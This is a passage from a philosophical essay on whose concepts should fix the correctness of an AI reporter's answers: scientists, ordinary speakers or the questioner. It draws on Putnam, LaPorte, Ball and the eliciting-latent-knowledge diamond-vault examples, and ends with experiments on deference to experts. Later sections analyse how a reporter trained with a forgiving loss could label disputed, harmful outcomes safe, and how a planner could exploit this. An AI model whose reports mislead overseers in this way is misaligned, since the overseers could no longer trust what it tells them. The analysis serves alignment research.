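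De Brabanter and Leclercq classify the assumptions speakers make, usually without thinking, about what fixes a word's meaning, and those assumptions could be wrong. They rely on invented dialogues and claim only that people could plausibly disagree in these ways. Their reading of "arthritis" is also questionable, because in Burge's story dictionary writers and informed lay people shared the doctors' usage. But the difference between defining a word and knowing about a thing doesn't depend on that example.

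### The case for scientists

Scientists can correct mistakes that people would want corrected. Derek Ball, in *Metasemantic Ethics*, imagines Anita, who believes that mushrooms are plants. She would accept a biologist's correction, but she rarely talks about mushrooms and dies without learning of her mistake. Philosophers who give experts authority over meaning will probably say that she used "plant" in the usual sense and so said something false. An AI that followed Anita's own usage would have confirmed a belief she would gladly have given up.

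Scientific categories also support predictions. Jacob McDowell, in *Externalism without Essentialism*, defines a natural kind as a class of things that share a theoretically important property, so that someone who knows a thing belongs to the class can infer other facts about it. A jeweler who knows that a ring is gold can predict how it will react to acid and at what temperature it will melt, which matters to the ring's owner as well as to chemists. Neither prediction would be safe if the jeweler knew only that the ring was yellow and shiny.

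According to Ball, Sanford Goldberg argued in 2009 that the standards for a public word concern how it applies to things in the world, so the people who know most about those things are best placed to spell the standards out. Ball agrees that it would usually be best to let them do so, but he points out that people who know less can also set a standard, even if it would be better if they didn't.

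Ball's distinction matters even to a developer who wants to pick whoever would set the best correctness standard, because the AI's users will understand its answers in their own sense of the words. If the developer adopts a better category that users don't share, the answers may be correct by the developer's standard and still mislead users.

### Whales, bears and genes

The philosopher of biology John Dupré denies that everyday categories are imprecise early versions of scientific ones. In *Are Whales Fish?*, an essay excerpted in The MIT Press Reader, he argues that whales used to be fish, because people once called them fish and he doubts that such a well-entrenched everyday classification could be shown to be wrong. He thinks people were then "duped" into changing their minds for bad reasons. But he thinks people today are also right to say that whales aren't fish, because nearly all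 educated people are now confident of it.

Dupré's broader position is promiscuous realism, the view that organisms fall into many overlapping kinds, all of them real, and that people's interests determine which ones they pick out. Wilson (1996), in *Promiscuous Realism*, objected that biologists might still integrate their competing conceptions of a species into one. Dupré replied that year that he couldn't rule this out but that the evidence against it was stronger than Wilson allowed. Even if biologists did settle on one conception, it wouldn't follow that cooks and anglers should adopt it.

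Biologists do not currently have a single scheme for classifying organisms. Henry Taylor (2019) argues that the ABC island bear correctly belongs to more than one species, depending on what a biologist wants to explain. He also thinks both biologists and everyone else would do better to give up the category of fish, so the dispute about whales is not really between scientific and everyday usage.

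De Brabanter and Leclercq borrow a similar example from the philosopher Edouard Machery. One speaker says that a gene is a stretch of DNA with certain chemical features and recurring patterns. Another says that it must also have a suitable evolutionary history. The speakers disagree about whether a stretch of DNA is a gene if it helps produce proteins but has no evolutionary significance. Both defer to scientists and may know everything about the DNA. A developer who has set G to "scientists" still has to choose between biochemists and evolutionary biologists.

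### Whether the boundary was there to find

The case for deferring to scientists looks stronger in chemistry, because chemists largely agree on how to classify substances. Hendry (2006) argues in *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds* that atomic number determines what the names of elements refer to, so "gold" covers whatever has atomic number 79. He finds compounds more difficult. Water varies so much at the molecular level that "water is H₂O" seems false on some readings.

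In *Water is not H2O* (2006), Michael Weisberg criticizes philosophers for assuming that each everyday kind corresponds to one scientific kind. Chemists often use kind terms in ways that depend on context. When they need to avoid ambiguity, they use a large set of more precise terms, none of which by itself matches the everyday word "water".

Impurities raise a related problem. Putnam later suggested that a liquid could count as water if it contained less than about 20 percent impurities. *Dwatery ocean* (Massimi 2012) recounts LaPorte's reply that the Great Salt Lake in Utah contains 28 percent. Raising the limit enough to include the lake would also make a jellyfish, a tomato and an infant count as water.

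In *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, LaPorte (2004) argues that scientists often decide what a word covers when they seem to discover it. He accepts that people introduce many words by pointing to samples. But investigation often reveals several kinds that the samples could belong to, and the word's earlier use doesn't settle which of them it names. Scientists then refine the word, which LaPorte counts as a change in its meaning.

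Jade is one of LaPorte's main examples. Putnam mentioned only that the word covers two minerals. According to the review of LaPorte's book in Metapsychology, Chinese speakers used the word for nephrite and later came across jadeite, which looked similar but had a different structure. They were in the position of an Earth visitor who finds XYZ on Twin Earth, and on Putnam's account they should have refused to call the new mineral jade. After some debate, they accepted it as jade. LaPorte holds that neither choice would have been a mistake.

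The public doesn't always follow the experts in such cases either. Dupré, reviewing the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that experts persuaded people to stop calling whales fish but never encouraged them to stop calling both minerals jade. He sees no consistent policy behind this. He adds that people classifying animals are not usually interested in "keeping up to date with current scientific beliefs about evolutionary history."

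LaPorte's example of heavy water is more contentious. Heavy water, or D₂O, contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron, in place of ordinary hydrogen. LaPorte imagines a planet with an ocean of it. He argues that chemists on Earth could have decided that it wasn't water, and that they made a vague word more precise by counting it as a kind of water.

Massimi gives two replies. First, nobody on Earth had a natural sample of heavy water that they could point to and name as a separate substance, since only about 150 in every million hydrogen atoms in nature are deuterium. Chemists also classify elements by atomic number, which is the same for deuterium and ordinary hydrogen. Second, a useful name for a kind has to be projectible, meaning that people can rely on it to draw conclusions about unexamined cases from examined ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that some words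 fail this test. If "grue" means green when examined before a certain date and blue otherwise, every emerald examined before that date is grue, but nobody should predict that later ones will look blue. Massimi argues that a word that treats D₂O as something other than water faces a similar problem, unless its defender brings back Putnam's assumption that composition fixes what the word refers to.

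Massimi's replies make it implausible that chemists could just as well have drawn the boundary elsewhere, since the periodic table gave them good reasons for their choice. But she says that her point about isotopes assumes the current table. She also mentions Paul Needham, who classifies substances by their thermodynamic behavior and would therefore count heavy water as a separate substance. Chemists can have excellent reasons for drawing a boundary in one place even if they didn't discover it there. Massimi grants that LaPorte's argument works better in biology, where rival schools of classification compete.

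Putnam thought that interests help determine which properties are important, and he later cited Dupré's promiscuous realism with approval. McDowell argues that this relativity to interests undermines Putnam's verdict that XYZ, the liquid on Twin Earth, was never water. Putnam needed a single notion of "same substance" to reach that verdict, but if kinds depend on interests, different theories may supply different notions, and some might count XYZ and water as the same substance.

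### Experts who misuse their authority

If experts can change what other people mean, they can do so for bad reasons. Ball imagines a midnight meeting of the International Association of Experts in Arthritis, where the members agree to apply "arthritis" to various diseases of the joints, bones and muscles to bring their clinics more business. They tell patients that scientists have discovered a common cause, and the patients defer to them as usual.

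If the plot continues for decades, until the new usage has spread to textbooks, dictionaries and nearly all speakers, the word's extension has surely changed. Ball notes that even someone who gives experts no special authority can accept this, because the doctors have changed how everyone speaks. It is harder to say what patients mean the morning after the meeting, when only the doctors have changed their usage.

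Whether the conspiracy succeeds depends on what makes someone an expert. If experts are the people who can get others to adopt their usage, it may succeed at once. If experts must also know about the disease and act on that knowledge, the conspiracy seems to fail, because the conspirators acted from greed. But they do know that "arthritis," in the sense they have just given it, can occur in muscles, so to rule them out, this account would have to require that their usage come from their understanding of the disease. Ball also considers whether experts need our informed consent, which the conspirators' lies would invalidate, but Anita never had an occasion to consent to anything.

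Ball doubts that examples can settle the matter. The accounts based on influence and on knowledge agree about familiar cases such as elms and aluminum, and people have no clear intuition about the conspiracy. He also warns against rejecting the account based on influence just because its consequences are unpleasant.

More ordinary failings can have the same effect. In another of Ball's cases, scientists find that the condition behind rheumatoid arthritis also causes swelling elsewhere in the body. They could report that arthritis occurs outside the joints, or that the cause of arthritis does. They choose the first wording in good faith, but the clinics' profits unconsciously influence them. In a third case, a researcher named Dawn announces a similar discovery using the first wording, and her colleagues ignore her because of her race. When others rediscover it, they use the second wording,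 which becomes standard. Prejudice therefore helped determine what "arthritis" covers, although the medical facts would have been the same with either wording.

Ball sees nothing especially wrong with a wider meaning for "arthritis," as long as research and treatment don't suffer, and faults the conspirators for lying. But he thinks a new meaning can itself be harmful for what he calls significant words, such as "person" and "freedom." He imagines colonial scientists who sincerely reject racism but have absorbed it from their culture. They conclude that the people of an invaded continent are not persons, and eventually most speakers treat this as true by definition.

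In a case based on real events, many psychologists in the late 1960s sincerely believed that their research justified calling homosexuality a mental disorder. Gay rights activists disrupted the profession's work until it proposed a new usage, under which a condition is a disorder only if it harms the people who have it. Ball thinks the activists were right, even if some of their methods would usually be wrong. He finds it plausible that changing the meaning of such words requires something like the consent of the people they describe, but leaves the explanation to other work. Those people would then have a say, though none of the three main candidates for G quite captures them, since they may be neither scientists nor questioners and are often a small minority of ordinary users.

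Choosing ordinary users for G gives only limited protection against bad experts, because once a conspiracy has fully succeeded, ordinary users speak as the conspirators wanted.

### The case for ordinary users

Everyday categories serve purposes that scientific ones may not. De Brabanter and Leclercq describe two people arguing about whether a tomato salad is a fruit salad. One says it is, because a tomato develops from the ovary of a flower and bears seeds. The other replies that nobody uses "fruit" that way. A cook who served the tomatoes to someone who had ordered fruit salad would have made a mistake, however much botany the cook knew.

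Many words have no specialists to defer to. Burge noted that some people apply "red" to shades slightly beyond its usual range and give in when other speakers "confidently correct them in unison." Ball concludes that the only experts on "red" are other speakers, since color scientists don't seem especially relevant. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that "game" has no definition, only a family of uses that resemble one another in different ways. Many speakers grasp this pattern imperfectly, but the community's usage still determines what the word covers.

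Another, more general argument for ordinary users is that if nearly everyone uses a word in a certain way for long enough, nearly every theory allows that it means what they use it to mean, while experts' usage has no such guarantee. Ball describes Ansel, who thinks that mushrooms are plants and refuses to change his mind when biologists and people with dictionaries correct him. According to Ball, most philosophers would say that Ansel no longer means by "plant" what the experts mean. (Cappelen and Deutsch, who hold that the gurus' follower still means arthritis, would presumably disagree.) If one stubborn speaker can stop deferring to experts, a whole population surely can. Experts' authority over a common word therefore seems to depend on other speakers' willingness to defer.

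But ordinary usage can contain serious mistakes. Dupré's argument seems harmless when the question is whether whales are fish. The same reasoning, applied to Ball's colonial example, would imply that the colonizers were right about who was a person once their usage was well entrenched. Dupré doesn't claim this, since he was writing about everyday biology. A defender of ordinary usage could reply that the colonizers' word had acquired a different and vicious meaning, which is why Ball's campaigners want to abandon it. But a defender who says this can no longer use that word to say what the colonizers got wrong.

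It is also unclear which speakers belong to the community. De Brabanter and Leclercq imagine Tom, a Briton in the United States, whose American partner tells him to put on his pants. He is wearing underpants, so he answers that he already has pants on. Each defers to common usage in their own country. Similar disagreements arise between age groups. De Brabanter and Leclercq also mention people who think speakers should defer only to Indigenous peoples on words such as "Native American."

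Ordinary users may also want scientists to decide. Anita was prepared to let biologists correct her, so deferring to her intentions about mushrooms would mean deferring to the biologists. The two candidates for G therefore differ only where users would refuse correction. But it isn't always clear what users would accept. Ball worries that the same person might agree to follow different apparent experts in different circumstances, which would support incompatible meanings for the word.

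### Whether sorting words by type helps

One compromise is to assign authority by type of word. Scientists would have authority over natural kind terms, the relevant profession over technical terms, and ordinary speakers over everyday words. Evaluative words such as "freedom" might need some other arrangement. This works when everyone agrees on a word's type, and it rules out some poor choices, such as asking physicists what counts as a game.

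Contested words cause trouble because people disagree about what type of word they are. The people arguing about tomato salad may both know what botanists and cooks mean by "fruit," but one treats it as a natural kind term and the other as an everyday word. De Brabanter and Leclercq consider such disagreements deeper than those about which experts or which community to follow. Someone who accepts that experts define a word can fairly easily adopt a new definition, but someone who thinks that usage or the nature of the thing fixes the meaning has no reason to.

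Their most elaborate example is an argument over whether the runner Caster Semenya should compete in women's athletics. One speaker relies on what people usually call a woman, another on a testosterone limit set by World Athletics, a third on genetics and a fourth on the idea that a person raised as a woman is one. Each appeals to a different source of meaning, but they are also arguing about who should be allowed to compete. A sports federation could settle that question with an entry rule without deciding what "woman" means elsewhere.

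People who agree about a word's type may still disagree about what it covers. Two people may both treat "torture" as a technical term but disagree about whether waterboarding is torture, because one uses the United Nations' definition, which refers to severe suffering, and the other uses a much narrower one that the US Department of Justice gave in 2002. Classifying the word as technical would give authority to official lawyers, including those of a government whose own conduct might be in question. Someone who classifies it as evaluative would reject that authority.

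We also can't always tell a word's type in advance. Longy, in *Do we need two notions of natural kind?*, observes that "jade" had all the features of a natural kind term until the 1860s. Anyone sorting words in 1850 would have put it with "gold." Longy thinks LaPorte's account of the case is inconsistent and proposes separating scientific natural kinds from common ones. This distinction is a reasonable way to describe the history, but no one in 1850 could have used it to predict which kind jade would turn out to be.

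Philosophers also use "natural kind" differently depending on their field. According to Judith Crane (2021), philosophers of language ask what kinds would have to be like for words to refer to them directly, while philosophers of science ask what role kinds play in research. *Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds* (2019) proposes that a classification should serve the function people intend for it, scientific or not, and that how it does so should depend on the world and not merely on how people think about it. A cook's category of fruit might well pass this test, because sweetness is a real property that affects how a dessert tastes. The botanist's category would pass too, so the test leaves open which function matters when someone asks whether a tomato is a fruit.

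### Past, present and future usage

Usage changes, so we have to specify when the members of G are speaking as well as who they are. Suppose a whaler in 1750 asks whether the whale he has just caught is a fish. On the traditional view, which LaPorte attacks, the answer was always no, and biologists later discovered this. Dupré thinks the answer in 1750 was yes. LaPorte thinks biologists later changed what "fish" meant, so they didn't show that earlier speakers had been wrong.

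In 1999 Henry Jackman proposed temporal externalism, the view that what a community does with a word later can help determine what the word meant earlier. Later speakers' decisions could therefore help make it true that the whaler's catch was not a fish. Ball likewise asks whether the doctors in his conspiracy, if they succeed, would change the meaning of "arthritis" or make it the case that the word had covered muscle diseases all along.

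Iikawa and Sasaki, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, give future theorists a role in settling what a name covers, to solve the qua problem. Someone who names a kind by pointing at a fossil is pointing at a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, but also at a dinosaur, an animal and a big thing, and the pointing doesn't determine which of these the name is for. LaPorte thinks that a brief description usually solves the problem. For example, when Henry Fairfield Osborn published the name *Tyrannosaurus rex* in 1905, he specified that it was for a species. But many everyday words never had such a description, and later speakers would have the most to settle about those words.

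Temporal externalism would explain why people now say that whales were never fish, a way of talking that Thuns considers an illusion. But it makes what a word covers depend on later events that could have gone differently. Whether "jade" covered jadeite before anyone debated the question would depend on how the debate turned out. Bad actors who influenced later usage would also change what people had meant before. If enough people came to believe the doctors' claim that arthritis occurs in muscles, the claim would have been true when the doctors first made it.

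A developer can't consult future usage, but can separate what later speakers discover from how they choose to use words. Anita would want an answer that took account of undiscovered facts about mushrooms, but she has much less reason to want one that followed a future choice of wording. An idealized judge could therefore know everything the AI knows and still use words as people do now. Where present usage leaves a case open, as it once did for jadeite, that judge would have to say so. Letting future usage count would also create a problem peculiar to influential AI systems, because an AI's mistaken answers could become correct if enough people learned to use a word from them.

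## The argument for deferring to the person who asked the question

The person who asks a question usually needs the answer, while scientists and ordinary speakers rarely do. The questioner's reasons for asking also affect which answers would be useful. The way Christiano and colleagues limit their problem gives some support to deferring to the questioner, though they don't defend the questioner as an authority on meaning.

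### Narrow elicitation

Christiano and colleagues call their goal narrow elicitation. The AI has to answer questions that already mean something to the human, and only in cases that would leave no doubt "to someone who understood what was happening." It doesn't have to teach people new concepts or decide borderline cases. There may even be important events the human has no way to ask about, and the AI may attribute these to chance.

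Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. People expect no explanation beyond randomness, so an AI asked why he said 7 may answer "randomness" even if tiny machines in Bob's brain produced the number. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris," people assume that Bob knows the answer and is being honest. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls such facts, the AI would plainly be wrong to say he answered because he learned it in school. The machines may be equally strange in both cases, but they contradict something the human believed only in the second. A neuroscientist might want to hear about both, so this standard depends on the questioner's beliefs rather than the expert's.

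The training methods in the report have the same tendency. In a sketch of the computer code, a single object called "Human" both poses the questions and scores the answers, and a comment specifies that the question should be one the human thinks has an unambiguous answer. Elsewhere, Christiano and colleagues suggest a forgiving rule for scoring an answer A against an alternative A′:

loss(A) = 1 if A is unambiguously worse than A′, and 0 otherwise

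If the human can't say which answer is better, both get a loss of 0, so a disputed case has no effect on what the AI learns.

The definition doesn't specify who the "someone" with full understanding is. If "someone" means any competent person, narrow elicitation excludes every question on which informed people disagree. If it means the human who asked, a question can be unambiguous even though a chemist would answer it differently from the asker. Because the report models only one human, the choice between these readings doesn't arise.

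Friedl and colleagues noticed a related gap in the report, which doesn't specify from whom the "latent" knowledge is hidden. The same fact can be hidden from one person and visible to another. They define it as hidden from whoever asks the questions, which in their setup means the developers. But this definition settles only whose ignorance the answer should remove. They avoid the question of whose words to use by giving every variable a unique name and having each question refer to one of them.

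### Miasma, the chair and the strawberry

Christiano and colleagues discuss several borderline cases to clarify what they want. In one, about sick party guests, they would like an AI that knows about viruses to tell overseers who believe in miasma that miasma was present. Modern physicians would say miasma does not exist, so this is their clearest example of following the questioners against the scientists. They regard clarifying such cases as a problem for philosophy, not machine learning.

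In another example, an AI describes the world in terms of constantly changing physical fields, while its overseers think in terms of solid objects. Someone asks, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" Ordinarily the AI should say yes. The AI may not need the concept of a chair, but the human uses "the same chair" to explain why the chair at 7:06 looks like the one at 7:05. If someone had swapped in a lookalike during that minute, that explanation would be unambiguously wrong.

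If someone instead replaced the chair piece by piece during that minute, people might well disagree about whether it was the same chair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Constitution* recounts Plutarch's version of this puzzle, the ship of Theseus. The ship's parts were all gradually replaced, and Athenian philosophers argued about it when it went on display. Christiano and colleagues leave the puzzle open. They want the AI to tell whether the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it or because someone chose matching parts. People can agree about which of these is true even if they disagree about the word "same".

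A single person may also be undecided. *How to Test the Ship of Theseus* (2020), which disputes what a survey experiment on the ship can show, emphasizes that people feel ambivalent about puzzles such as the sentence "this sentence is false." A questioner who is just as ambivalent about the chair has no settled concept for an AI to follow, so deferring to the questioner does not guarantee an answer.

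In the last example, someone asks an AI to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch. It is unclear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so Christiano and colleagues don't require a correct answer to "Is that really a strawberry?" They suggest asking where the object came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from another plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. If the AI assembled the fruit directly, it might only be able to say that something beyond human understanding happened, but that answer would be enough to show that nobody picked the fruit from a plant.

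The chair and strawberry cases both replace a disputed question about what a thing is with a clearer one about how it came to be there. This helps someone who wants to know whether anything abnormal has happened, but not people who agree about a thing's history and disagree about whether that history matters, as they do with laboratory-grown diamonds.

### What the answer is for

The main argument for deferring to the questioner is that people usually ask questions to decide what to do. An answer that is true in someone else's sense of the words can still lead to a decision the questioner regrets. Someone who needs a diamond for the tip of a cutting tool can use any stone with the right structure and shape. If she plans to sell the diamond, she also cares whether it was mined. If it belonged to her grandmother, no other stone will do. Unlike a mineralogist, she knows which of these differences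 matters to her.

*Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, a short online essay, offers a more general reason. Narrow elicitation means trying to teach an AI human concepts without teaching it human values. The training data would include questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" but not "Should we go ahead with this plan?" According to the essay, people revise their concepts when they meet sufficiently strange situations, and how they revise them depends on what they value. An AI could therefore learn everyone's present concepts perfectly from factual questions and still be unable to predict how people would extend them.

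The essay only sketches this argument and refers to human values in general, but people value different things. If values determine how a concept extends to new cases, a dealer and a granddaughter may disagree about what counts as "the diamond" in a new case, and it seems reasonable to defer to the one whose decision depends on the answer.

However, an answer that uses the questioner's concept may not serve their purpose. The overseers who ask about miasma presumably want to avoid getting sick. If the AI says that miasma was present, it uses the word as they do, but they may respond by burning incense to sweeten the air. To serve their purpose, the AI would have to go beyond their concept and tell them that the illness passes from person to person.

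Some questioners also have purposes that don't deserve support. A factory owner who asks whether the factory is safe may prefer a sense of "safe" in which it is. The workers didn't ask the question, but they have more at stake in the answer.

### Questioners who disagree or never see the answer

Christiano and colleagues write as if an AI served one person, but they say in a footnote that their discussion of how an AI could act on someone's behalf applies almost unchanged to a firm, a bureaucracy, a group of friends or a neighborhood. That is plausible for decisions, because groups already have ways to appoint people to make them, but groups have fewer ways to agree on what they meant by a question.

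Suppose a brother and sister inherit the diamond in the vault. She wants to keep it because it was their grandmother's, and he wants half of what it would sell for. A thief replaces it with another mined stone of the same grade. When they jointly ask whether the diamond is still there, she would want to be told that it is gone, while he has lost nothing he cares about. An AI could give each of them a separate answer, but if the answer determines whether an alarm goes off, the system can use only one.

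The person who writes a question may not be the person who relies on the answer. In Christiano and colleagues' code, one human does both, and Friedl and colleagues explicitly identify the questioner with the developers. But suppose a company trains the reporter before selling the vault, and its staff label the answer "yes" whenever any diamond is on the pedestal. The buyer later reads "yes" and concludes that her grandmother's stone is safe. The argument from purpose favors her because she makes the decision, but the company chose the words and labels without her. It would have to anticipate what she wants to know, for example by training the reporter to report whether the stone is the one she put there.

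### Following the questioner's own deference

Questioners often only half understand the words they use. If Burge's patient asks an AI whether his arthritis has spread to his thigh, an AI using his own understanding of the word could answer "yes." That answer could lead him to treat the wrong disease. He accepts his doctor's correction, which shows that he wants the doctors' sense of the word.

One compromise is to let each questioner choose the authority. In the notation used earlier for the correctness standard, G would no longer be the same group for every question:

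G = d(p, t)

Under this rule, what a term in a question covers is settled by the people whose use of it the questioner would defer to. Burge's patient would defer to doctors about "arthritis," and most people would defer to other speakers about "game." The granddaughter would defer to no one else about "the diamond." The rule explains why scientists seem to have authority over some words and not others, and it treats their authority as something questioners grant.

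Deferring to the questioner works well when they have a clear and stable disposition to defer, but many people don't. As Ball worries, someone might follow different apparent experts in different circumstances. An owner may decide that gemologists should settle what "diamond" covers if she first hears about crystal structure, but choose dealers if she first hears about resale prices. She could learn the same facts in either order, so "fully informed" doesn't pick out a single state of mind. Christiano and colleagues' forgiving scoring rule might accept both answers, but that would leave the choice between them unsettled.

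Deference can also be circular. A jeweler may say that "diamond" should mean whatever customers expect it to mean, while the customers say that they mean whatever jewelers do. Since each defers to the other, neither decides what the word covers.

In other cases the rule seems to give the wrong answer. Cappelen and Deutsch describe a man who follows religious gurus and defers to them about arthritis. If the gurus teach that it can occur in the thigh, an AI using this rule would tell him that he has it there. A developer could ask whom he would defer to if he knew more medicine. But if he knew enough to recognize that the gurus were unreliable on medicine, he might have little need to defer to anyone.

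Christiano and colleagues propose a similar chain of trust for choosing actions. Each person picks whoever they would most trust to decide next, usually a slightly later version of themselves but sometimes someone wiser. That person picks another, and after many steps the last delegate evaluates the AI's plans. Christiano and colleagues admit that small errors at each step could send the process off course, though they think people run much the same risk in ordinary life.

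Using a chain of delegates to settle what words cover has the advantage of leaving hard cases to people who have thought about them longer. But people choose their delegates by asking the AI what has happened to each candidate, such as whether that person has eaten. The AI therefore has to understand ordinary questions before the chain can start, so the chain can't be what gives those questions their meaning.

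### Four stones on a pedestal

Suppose the vault's owner keeps her grandmother's mined diamond on the pedestal. One day, the stone there is one of the following:

- the original diamond
- a laboratory-grown diamond of the same size, cut and clarity
- another mined diamond that matches it equally well
- a glass copy

A chemist, a typical buyer and the owner watch the same video, in which all four look alike. Each then learns everything about the stone, including its history and the position of every atom, and answers the question "Is the diamond still there?" The chemist takes "the diamond" to mean a stone with the composition and structure of diamond. The buyer takes it to mean a mined diamond of the same quality, and the owner takes it to mean the stone she inherited. The answers in the table are illustrative guesses, not survey results.

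| On the pedestal | Chemist | Typical buyer | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A laboratory-grown diamond | Yes | No | No |
| Another mined diamond | Yes | Yes | No |
| A glass copy | No | No | No |

Before learning the facts, all three judges would have said yes in every case. Once they learn the facts, they all correctly change their answer to no for the glass copy, but they disagree about the two substitute diamonds.

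A developer might not notice this during training. If the training cases include only untouched originals and obvious glass copies, a reporter could follow any of the three columns and get a perfect score, just as the direct translator and the human simulator both get every easy scene right. More examples of these two kinds wouldn't help. The developer would have to include the substitutes and decide whose labels to use for them.

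A majority vote doesn't solve the problem. Two of the three judges say no to the laboratory-grown stone, which matches the owner's answer. But two say yes to the other mined stone, so by majority vote her diamond would count as still there after a thief had taken it.

The three judges disagreed about the other mined stone only because they interpreted the owner's question differently. Asked "Is this the same stone as yesterday?", they all say yes for the original and no for everything else. Asked "Is there a diamond on the pedestal?", they all say yes for the other mined stone. The owner has the best claim to say what she was asking.

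The chemist still says that the laboratory-grown stone on the pedestal is a diamond, and the buyer still says that it isn't. The owner's purpose doesn't settle this, because her grandmother's stone is gone either way. She might side with either of them or not care. So her authority over which question she asked doesn't give her authority over what "diamond" covers. The argument from purpose strongly supports the first kind of authority but gives much weaker support to the second.

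An AI that can answer in sentences could often avoid the dispute. It could say, "Someone has taken your stone and left a laboratory-grown one of the same size and cut." All three judges would accept this, and each could draw their own conclusion. But this works only if the reader has time for the explanation and understands its words. An automated system that checks thousands of plans needs a yes or no.

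### Whether disputed cases matter for safety

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. An AI would only have to keep people safe while they grew wiser, and they could later answer the hard questions about what they want. If the world is going well, they argue, seeing that people are safe takes no subtle judgment. If it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, "something has already gone wrong," so the AI doesn't need to answer correctly in such cases.

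This makes sense as advice about research, because known training methods may fail even on clear questions. Friedl and colleagues assumed that every question is unambiguous when they proved their impossibility result, so settling whose concepts to use would not remove that obstacle.

The claim is less convincing when applied to the world. People already disagree about whether someone with a well-controlled chronic illness is healthy, even when nothing has gone wrong. A shopper who asks an AI for the cheapest diamond of a certain size may feel cheated by a laboratory-grown one, although no thief was involved. These disputes don't threaten anyone's survival, so the claim is more plausible if it covers only catastrophes.

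Things can also go badly wrong without any ambiguity. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer and, five years later, decides to devote his time to making paperclips. He may be alive, healthy and happy throughout. They say that narrow elicitation would not detect this manipulation, because it does not distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people can't follow. They hope to handle the problem separately, by comparing this future with others that looked equally good in advance. In most of those, he has no interest in paperclips.

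A more direct worry is that the AI may bring about disputed cases itself. The SmartVault searches through many plans, and a more powerful system might search through far more. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one plan in a million leads to an outcome whose safety informed people would dispute, and that the system considers 10 million independently chosen plans. The probability that it considers at least one such plan is

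1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10⁷) ≈ 0.99995.

An AI that considers disputed plans won't necessarily choose them, but its search will favor them if they use fewer resources or do better on some other measure. The forgiving scoring rule makes this worse, because a reporter that labels every disputed outcome safe isn't penalized in training. Something would indeed have gone wrong by the time the case became ambiguous, but the AI would have caused it with a plan that its reporter had labeled safe.

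The obvious remedy is to let the reporter answer "unclear" and have the system carry out only plans that get a clear yes. Nobody would need to decide exactly where "diamond" or "healthy" stops applying. The diamond's owner could insist on plans that leave it untouched. This fits Christiano and colleagues' reasoning, since an ambiguous outcome would count as a failure. But the remedy would also rule out some good plans, such as an unfamiliar medical treatment that leaves people in a condition nobody has yet learned to describe.

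The reporter would still have to recognize unclear cases. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) says that elicitation methods should ideally give confidence scores that help distinguish questions a model can answer from those too difficult or ambiguous for it to answer decisively. But difficulty and ambiguity are different problems. A reporter might know the position of every atom in a laboratory-grown diamond and still not know whether its owner would call it a diamond. If developers tested its confidence scores only on questions where it lacked information, they might not notice that it was overconfident about whether a word applies.

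The argument about values applies here too. Turning a diamond into its own mirror image would change nothing its owner cares about, but doing the same to her dog would kill it. An AI therefore seems to need to know what people care about to tell which strange changes should make an answer unclear. It could reduce this need by treating every unfamiliar change as suspect. Christiano and colleagues similarly suggest keeping people's surroundings close to the conditions people are adapted to.

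Whether the answer is "unclear" depends on whose disagreement counts. If only the owner's judgment matters, the answer for another mined diamond on the pedestal is a clear no. If the chemist and the buyer also have a say, the answer is unclear. The system would reject a plan that swapped the stones in either case. But if a shopper wants any diamond at all, requiring the buyer to agree would rule out laboratory-grown stones the shopper might have liked. Each additional judge makes the system more cautious and gives someone who didn't ask the question a veto over what the questioner can have.

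## Experiments on whether ordinary speakers follow expert verdicts

Putnam presented the division of linguistic labor as an empirical claim but supported it with imagined cases. Psychologists have since tested whether people change how they apply a word when they hear what experts think. The results bear most directly on the idea that each questioner should choose the authority, because that idea works only if people have fairly definite dispositions to defer.

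### Biologists, shoppers and a modified salmon

In *Deference in Categorisation* (2001), the psychologist Nick Braisby wanted to test psychological essentialism, the theory that people believe a hidden inner nature makes a thing what it is. He reasoned that if people think genes make a salmon a salmon, they should follow experts on genes.

He gave psychology students short stories in which they had just bought an apple, a potato, a salmon or a chicken. According to the packaging, the food had been altered in some way, but it looked, felt, smelled and tasted just like the ordinary kind. The students answered yes or no to a question such as "Is the object that you have bought a salmon?"

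The first 68 students heard nobody else's opinion. When the packaging said only that the food was genetically modified, they answered yes 96% of the time. The figure fell to 57% when about half the genetic material came from the same broader group (other fish, for the salmon) and to 52.5% when half came from outside it.

Braisby also described foods with nearly all their genetic material replaced, but the paper reports the result inconsistently. The text gives 41.7% yes answers overall, while the results table lists 44% for material from the same group and 47.5% for material from outside it, which average about 46%. The averages in the text would make sense if the 47.5% were about 39%. Either way, many students called something a salmon when hardly any of its genes came from one.

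Another 90 students read the stories with an added sentence saying that, according to most biologists, the object was or was not a salmon. Each student saw every food twice, once with each verdict. A further 62 students read the same stories with "shoppers" in place of "biologists." The table shows the percentage of yes answers. The swing is the percentage after a yes verdict minus the percentage after a no verdict.

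| Alteration | No verdict given | Biologists say no → yes | Swing | Shoppers say no → yes | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified, extent not stated | 96.0 | 24.4 → 87.5 | 63.1 | 63.6 → 86.4 | 22.8 |
| Half the genes from the same group | 57.0 | 23.3 → 85.8 | 62.5 | 45.0 → 71.3 | 26.3 |
| Half the genes from outside the group | 52.5 | 27.3 → 62.9 | 35.6 | 31.2 → 44.3 | 13.1 |

Biologists had more influence than shoppers in every condition. But different students heard from biologists, from shoppers and from nobody, so small differences between the groups may be due to chance. In the last row, for example, yes answers were less common when shoppers said yes than when nobody gave a verdict, and the shoppers' approval is unlikely to have caused that.

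Many students also rejected the biologists' verdicts. When half the genes came from outside the group, 37% of answers were no even though the biologists had said yes. One student objected that biologists don't get to define the apples people eat, because what matters is how they look and taste to everyone else. Braisby called this pattern conditional deference, because people followed the experts less when the verdict went against their own view.

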